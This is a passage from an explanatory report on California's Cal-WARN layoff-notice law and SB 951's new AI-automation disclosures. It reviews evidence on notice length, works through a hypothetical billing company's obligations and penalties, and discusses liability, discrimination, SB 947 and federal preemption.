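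Help that starts after a layoff has a better record. Mathematica, a research firm, evaluated the federal programs for displaced workers and other adults. It found that one-to-one help from staff was effective but that the programs still needed to find effective approaches to training. Public services may therefore get the most from early notice by using it to tell workers where to get help later. SB 617 already put the local board's contact details in every layoff notice.

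### Sixty days or ninety?

A 90-day rule would almost certainly produce longer notice, since employers in New York gave about 30 more days under that state's 90-day rule. How much that would help workers is less certain. Bhagia's comparison of workers who had one to two months' notice with those who had more than two months comes closest to the choice California faced, but the categories are wide. The first includes people who had five weeks, and the second includes people who had half a year. The average difference in notice between the groups could easily exceed 30 days, so an extra 30 days would probably keep fewer than 8 in 100 workers out of unemployment.

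The Swedish estimate is for one extra month of notice given to long-serving office workers in their fifties who already had more than six months. Workers with that much notice may gain little from another month, but people in their fifties often find it hard to get hired, so they may need the time more than most.

The cost to an employer of giving an extra month's notice depends on whether it delays the layoff or announces it earlier. Suppose it is replacing a worker who earns $6,000 a month. If it keeps her a month longer and her productivity falls by 37%, it loses about $2,200 worth of work. If software already does her job, the employer could lose the full $6,000. If it instead announces the layoff a month earlier and keeps the original date, it pays no extra wages, and its only costs come from lower effort and early departures.

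Companies that plan their automation well ahead should often be able to announce layoffs earlier. But Swedish employers hardly moved their announcements forward and instead kept workers on longer, perhaps because a seniority rule, which Cal-WARN doesn't have, made it hard to notify some workers before others.

Earlier announcements would also be less reliable. Fallick and colleagues matched layoff notices from five states with payroll records and found that many of the planned cuts did not happen in full. With 90 days' notice, employers would have to decide sooner and would probably warn more workers about layoffs that never happen.

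The evidence modestly supports 90 days' notice for planned automation, where the employer controls the timing. The case is weaker for a company that has suddenly lost its main customer, because Cal-WARN makes no exception for such shocks and the company might have to pay for a month of work it no longer needs. The February version of SB 951 would have required 90 days only for AI layoffs, so it fits this evidence better than a longer notice period for every layoff would.

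Legislators could also have extended the 60-day rule to more workers. In Malik and Rabier's study, notice increased most in the states that covered employers with fewer than 75 people, by 6.8 points, though the estimate is imprecise.

### When the occupation itself is shrinking

All of these studies use layoffs from before AI could do much office work. Most of the workers could look for the same kind of job at another company. A claims processor can't count on that if her whole industry is buying the same software, and 30 more days to search would help her little if other companies have stopped hiring for her job.

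The findings on who benefits are also hard to apply to AI. In Malik and Rabier's study, long notice reduced joblessness most among people with no education beyond high school, by 9.2 points. For people with more education, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. The Swedish office workers did benefit, but longer notice appeared either to make them less likely to change occupation or to have no effect on that, so their gains may have depended on openings in their existing occupations.

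People who have to change occupation probably need much more than 90 days. Homrighausen and Oberfichtner describe a full-time program in Austria, lasting about a year, that seems to have improved the job prospects of workers hit by structural change. The evidence for it is less rigorous than the evidence from their own experiment, and nobody could attend such a program while still working.

Swedish economists reached a similar conclusion about shrinking industries in SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023). They recommend targeting help at affected workers, ideally from the day they receive notice, to move them into new jobs instead of preserving their old ones. They warn that subsidies for shorter hours can slow this process. California's Work Sharing program, which Newsom's order seeks to expand, is such a subsidy. It suits companies with a temporary drop in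 sales better than companies that have automated the work for the long term.

Training could also begin before an employer plans any layoffs. According to the California Workforce Association, local boards may spend up to 20% of their federal money for adults and displaced workers on training people who still have jobs. If the boards can tell which occupations are shrinking, this could give workers in them far more time than any layoff notice.

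### Longer notice and more informative notice

SB 951 keeps the 60-day notice period and adds information about automation to the notice. The research on longer notice does not show whether the bill will help workers, because none of these studies varied what a notice contained.

The new information could still affect where people look for work. A claims processor who learns that her employer has lost a big client might reasonably apply to other insurers. If the notice instead lists the tasks that software will take over, she has a reason to consider a different occupation from the start. That could save her weeks of fruitless applications, or it could discourage her from applying for jobs that other insurers are still filling.

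The German experiment gives some reason for doubt, because early advice from a caseworker did not change how people searched for work. But the advice was mostly general job-search help and did not cover why the workers' old jobs were disappearing.

Researchers will find it hard to measure the effect of the disclosures once they begin. Most workers whose notices mention automation will have been replaced by software, and they may struggle to find new jobs whatever the notice tells them. A simple comparison with other laid-off workers could make the disclosures look harmful even if they helped.

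## What do the changes mean for employers?

From January 1, 2027, an employer that must give workers a Cal-WARN notice must also decide whether AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the job losses and, if so, add several details to the notice. An employer that lays off 60 people without notice could owe around $700,000. It is much less clear what an employer would owe if it sent the notice on time but left out AI.

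### Which questions come first?

SB 951 never creates a duty to give notice, so an employer should work out whether Cal-WARN applies before it thinks about causes:

1. Has the workplace had 75 or more people at any point in the past 12 months? If not, neither Cal-WARN nor SB 951 applies, though federal WARN still might.
2. Will the employer lay off at least 50 employees there within 30 days, close the site, or move it 100 miles or more? If not, it generally owes no state notice and no explanation.
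3. Is AI or other automated technology replacing or automating any of the positions? If not, an ordinary notice is enough.
4. Does that replacement account for all of the job losses, or for a substantial part of them? If not, an ordinary notice is again enough.
5. If it does, which jobs, job functions and type of technology must the employer list in the notice?

Deciding whether automation is a substantial cause is the hardest step, because the law gives no percentage and one layoff can support several honest answers, as with the Fresno support center. An unsure employer can disclose and count only the jobs that the technology is taking over. Whatever it decides, it should write down its reasons and figures at the time, because a memo from before the layoff will be more convincing than an explanation a lawyer puts together two years later.

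Some of the duties that employers have read about since February are not law:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 60 days' notice, with the contents that SB 617 added | In force |
| AI and automation details under SB 951 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Human review of some software-driven dismissals under SB 947 | Starts July 1, 2027 |
| Notice to the state when AI ends hiring for a job | Not law; the EDD may recommend one by January 1, 2028 |
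| Changes to Cal-WARN from the LWDA's review | Not law; most would need a bill |
| 90 days' notice and first bid on other jobs | Dropped from SB 951 |

Advice to employers may be out of date if it was based on a draft of SB 951. In *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, Burns (2026) advised them to identify who developed, sold or leased their AI systems, because the June draft would have required that information in the notice, but the final law doesn't. Ogletree Deakins (2026), working from the April draft, suggested that employers might take stock of the AI and automation tools they use. That suggestion is still useful, because a company will need such a list to name the type of technology behind a layoff.

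### Sixty layoffs on October 1, 2027

A hypothetical medical-billing company has 200 full-time employees at one site in Riverside, all with more than a year's service. It plans to lay off 60 of them on Friday, October 1, 2027. Of those, 45 are billing clerks whose work an AI system will take over, and 15 are salespeople whose jobs the company is cutting because a large client left.

Cal-WARN applies because the site has more than 75 people and the company is laying off more than 50 at once. Automation accounts for 45 of the 60 job cuts, or 75%, which is a substantial part on any reasonable reading.

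The company must give written notice to all 60 employees and the public bodies by Monday, August 2, which is 60 days before October 1. The company would be wise to send the notices a few days early, since a late notice costs far more than a few extra days of warning. If the August 2 notice promises services for the workers, the company must arrange them within 30 days, by September 1.

Federal WARN doesn't apply. The 60 layoffs are 30% of the workforce, just short of the required 33%, and shutting down the clerks' department doesn't count as a plant closing because 45 clerks are too few.

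### What would it cost to send no notice?

Suppose the company sends no notice and stops paying the 60 workers on October 1. Each earned $240 a day for a five-day week and received benefits worth $600 a month. The 60 days that begin on October 1 contain 42 weekdays:

back pay = 60 workers × 42 days × $240 = $604,800

benefits = 60 workers × 2 months × $600 = $72,000

civil penalty = 60 days × $500 = $30,000

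total = $706,800

The total leaves out medical bills that the health plan would have covered, and the workers' legal fees if they sue and win. It also includes back pay for working days only, though the statute sets a maximum of "60 days" without specifying working or calendar days. If a court counted every calendar day, back pay would rise to $864,000 and the total to $966,000.

An employer that gives notice late owes less than one that gives no notice. If the company sent its notices on August 23, it would owe for the 21 days it was late, 15 of them weekdays. On the same assumptions, it would owe $216,000 in back pay, $25,200 in benefits and a penalty of up to $10,500.

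The payments that reduce what the company owes include wages and the health premiums and pension contributions it pays for the worker, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1402*. Vacation pay that the worker had already earned does not count, and neither does severance required by contract. Other severance counts only if it is "voluntary and unconditional". Many companies offer severance only to workers who sign away their right to sue, and a court could well decide that such an offer is conditional.

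Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1403*, the company can avoid the $30,000 penalty by paying the workers within three weeks of the date it "orders" the layoff. That date may be earlier than the date the layoff takes effect. If managers gave the order on September 15, October 6 is a safer deadline than October 22.

### A timely notice that leaves out AI

Suppose the billing company sends its notices on August 2 but attributes all 60 layoffs to "restructuring". The workers get their full 60 days' notice, but neither they nor the state learns about the AI system.

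On a literal reading, the company owes no back pay for leaving out the AI details. Public.Law's text of section 1402 makes an employer liable if it fails to give employees the 60 days' written notice required by one paragraph of section 1401. The civil penalty depends on the next paragraph, which lists the public bodies to be notified. The AI details are in a separate subdivision, (d), which neither the liability rule nor the penalty rule mentions.

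The bill's history supports the literal reading. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in July extended the civil penalty to failing to give hiring disruption notices, but not to omitting the AI details from layoff notices. Legislators evidently knew how to attach a penalty to a new duty, and the final bill did not change the penalty section.

Workers would have good grounds to reply that the paragraphs that carry liability also leave out the separation date and the other contents federal law requires. If missing contents never led to liability, an employer could hand out a sheet that read "layoffs are coming" and owe nothing. To avoid that result, a court could decide that a notice counts only if it has everything section 1401 requires. The billing company would then owe the full $676,800 in back pay and benefits, as if it had sent no notice.

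A court could also treat the separation date as essential to a warning but the cause of the layoff as secondary. Federal regulations give this approach some support because they do not treat minor, inadvertent errors in a notice as violations, although a company that deliberately leaves AI out of its notice has not made an inadvertent error.

Lawyers' published comments don't settle the question. Littler notes that the penalty provisions are unchanged, which is consistent with either reading. Burns predicted in August that employers who failed to give the required notice would face back pay, benefits and civil penalties, but she was describing the June draft, which created a separate notice for AI layoffs. Under that draft, an employer that ignored AI could have failed to send a required notice, while under the final law it would have sent a single, incomplete one.

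The employer seems to have the better argument on back pay, but it isn't strong enough to justify risking $676,800 when the employer could add a few lines to a letter instead.

The Labor Commissioner may be a more immediate concern for employers than the courts. The section on the commissioner's powers, as the Assembly committee reproduced it in July, covers "the notice requirements in Section 1401" as a whole, so those powers should extend to the AI details. The commissioner could investigate an omission and order temporary relief, perhaps a corrected notice. It is less clear what fine the commissioner could impose, because the law sets no amount for leaving out the AI details.

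Workers probably can't use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf, to challenge missing details in a layoff notice. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the act bars suits over violations such as failing to post or file notices. Seyfarth was not writing about Cal-WARN, but missing details look like the kind of violation the exemption is meant to cover.

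### Different explanations for the same layoff

From January, the WARN notice a company sends to workers and the state may have to include a number of jobs and a list of tasks. Anyone can compare these with the company's other explanations of the layoff, such as those it gives investors on an earnings call or its own managers in a budget. Until now, the notice could rarely contradict those explanations because it did not have to give a reason.

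Suppose the billing company's chief executive tells investors in July that AI has replaced 60 people, and the notice in August reports 45. Shareholders who later lost money could cite the notice as evidence that the chief executive exaggerated, but that alone would not win a securities case. They must generally show that the statement was false and important to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their losses.

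The opposite mismatch would help laid-off workers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the unions behind SB 951 told legislators that Salesforce had laid off 4,000 customer support staff and had said AI did up to 50% of the company's work. Workers' lawyers would quote a statement like that if the company then sent a layoff notice that did not mention AI. The company might truthfully answer that its claim about the whole business did not apply to the site in question, but it would have to give that answer under oath.

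Internal plans can be the most damaging evidence because managers don't expect outsiders to read them. A slide with the goal "replace 45 clerks by October" would be hard to reconcile with a notice that gives restructuring as the reason for the layoffs. Plans can also show that a notice overstated AI's role. If the company's own tests found that the AI system could do the work of only 20 clerks, a notice that attributes 45 job cuts to AI is also wrong.

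The simplest precaution is to have the same few people check the notice, the investor statement and the internal figures before August 2. The notice and the investor statement can give different explanations, provided that both are true. For example, the company can tell investors that it is spending heavily on AI and tell the state that AI replaced 45 people.

### Age, job type and discrimination claims

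Either side in a discrimination case could also use a notice that lists automated jobs as evidence. Suppose 80 of the billing company's 200 employees are 50 or older, and it lays off 36 of them (45%) and 24 of the 120 younger employees (20%). A gap that large could prompt an age discrimination claim, though it wouldn't prove discrimination.

The company could cite the notice in its defense. If most of the older employees were billing clerks, and software did take over billing, the age gap in the layoffs may reflect which jobs disappeared. The company might still have to justify a decision that fell so heavily on one age group, but it would have a documented reason.

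The notice would help the workers if it didn't match what the company did. A 58-year-old clerk who handled disputes by phone might find that phone work is not among the automated functions the notice lists, and ask why the company chose her. If the company hired younger people a few months later to do the listed tasks, a jury might conclude that automation had been a pretext.

These are predictions, since no employer has yet had to make an SB 951 disclosure. The law gives workers facts that they would otherwise have to obtain in court, though it gives them no new right to sue for discrimination.

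### When software also chooses who goes

SB 951 is about technology that takes over work. SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day, is about software that helps employers decide whom to discipline or dismiss. A layoff can involve both kinds of technology. For example, a billing company that automates some of its clerks' work and needs only 25 of the 70 might score their performance with software and lay off the 45 with the lowest scores.

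From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system for a "disciplinary or termination decision", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must check the result against other information, such as managers' evaluations or the employee's work. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person corroborated the result.

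It is unclear whether choosing people for a layoff counts as a termination decision under SB 947, which doesn't define the term or mention layoffs. In Cal-WARN, "termination" means the closure of a site, which can't be the meaning here. The rule seems written for situations like that of a clerk who loses her job because software gave her a low score. But an employer could argue that the pairing with "disciplinary" limits the rule to people it fires for conduct or performance.

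The billing company would be safer assuming that SB 947 applies. On August 2 it would give each of the 45 clerks two documents, because the SB 947 notice must be a separate communication. If it ignored the rule and each clerk counted as one violation, the civil penalties would be $22,500. SB 947 excuses employers from "substantially similar" notices under other state laws only if those notices are about automated systems used for employment decisions. An SB 951 disclosure describes the technology that replaced the work, so the company would still have to provide it.

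If the company chose whom to lay off another way, such as by seniority, SB 947 would not apply to the layoff, even though AI had taken over the clerks' work.

State regulations on automated employment decisions, in effect since October 1, 2025, already impose anti-discrimination duties on employers that use scoring software, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. If the software gives older clerks lower scores, a manager's review may satisfy SB 947 without correcting the discrimination.

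### How much must an employer reveal about its technology?

SB 951 has no exemption for trade secrets, so an employer can't leave out an item because it considers the information confidential. But the items are fairly general and don't include the price of the system or how it works.

"A language model that reads medical records and assigns billing codes" would probably satisfy the law and reveal little to a competitor. "Productivity software" would reveal even less, but it might not count as a "specific category or type". The company should assume the description will become public. The EDD has to publish only a summary, but 60 departing employees will have copies of the notice, and some may go to work for competitors.

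The timing of a layoff notice may be more sensitive than the technology behind the layoff. News of the layoff will probably spread on the day the notices go out, so a publicly traded company needs to have its investor announcement ready by then.

### Cuts spread over several months

An employer can avoid both the state notice and the AI disclosure by spreading layoffs out, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose the billing company automates more slowly and lays off 25 people on each of October 1, November 1 and December 1. No 30-day period contains 50 layoffs, so Cal-WARN doesn't apply. If the company moves the second round from Monday, November 1, to Friday, October 29, the first two rounds fall within 30 days, and the company must give all 50 people 60 days' notice with the AI details.

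Under the original schedule, the company would owe federal notice unless the three rounds had separate causes. Federal law counts layoffs within a 90-day window together, and 75 people are 37.5% of the site's workforce. The notice wouldn't have to mention AI.

A company that schedules its layoffs 31 days apart seems to comply with the letter of state law, but its reasons for doing so could still matter in a federal case. An email recommending the gaps "to stay under WARN" would be strong evidence of evasion.

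### Could federal law override the disclosure?

Congress could override SB 951, but recent proposals have mostly targeted other kinds of state AI law. Congress twice dropped attempts to block state AI laws in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a five-year pause from a budget bill, and in December House leaders kept a similar measure out of the annual defense bill.

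The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework asking Congress to preempt, or override, state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). A law limited to that subject would not affect SB 951, which imposes duties on employers that lay people off, not on AI developers.

A bipartisan House proposal in June was potentially broader. It would have temporarily limited some state regulation of AI, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) listed hiring among the areas it could affect. Whether such a law reached layoff notices would depend on its definitions. If it blocked only state limits on how companies build or use AI, SB 951 should survive, because it doesn't limit automation and only requires employers to report some of the results. If it blocked any state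 rule that applies specifically to AI, the disclosure requirement would be at risk, though California could argue that SB 951 isn't specific to AI because it treats self-checkout machines the same way as language models.

The federal government can also pressure states without overriding their laws. A draft executive order from late 2025 would have restricted some federal funds for states with AI laws unless they agreed not to enforce those laws, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Such an order could give California a reason to stop enforcing SB 951, but it would not repeal the law or prevent workers from suing their employer.

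An employer planning layoffs for early 2027 should include the AI details unless Congress or a court has clearly removed the requirement. Even then, the rest of Cal-WARN would almost certainly remain, because its 60-day notice rule isn't specific to AI and has applied to layoffs of every kind since 2003.
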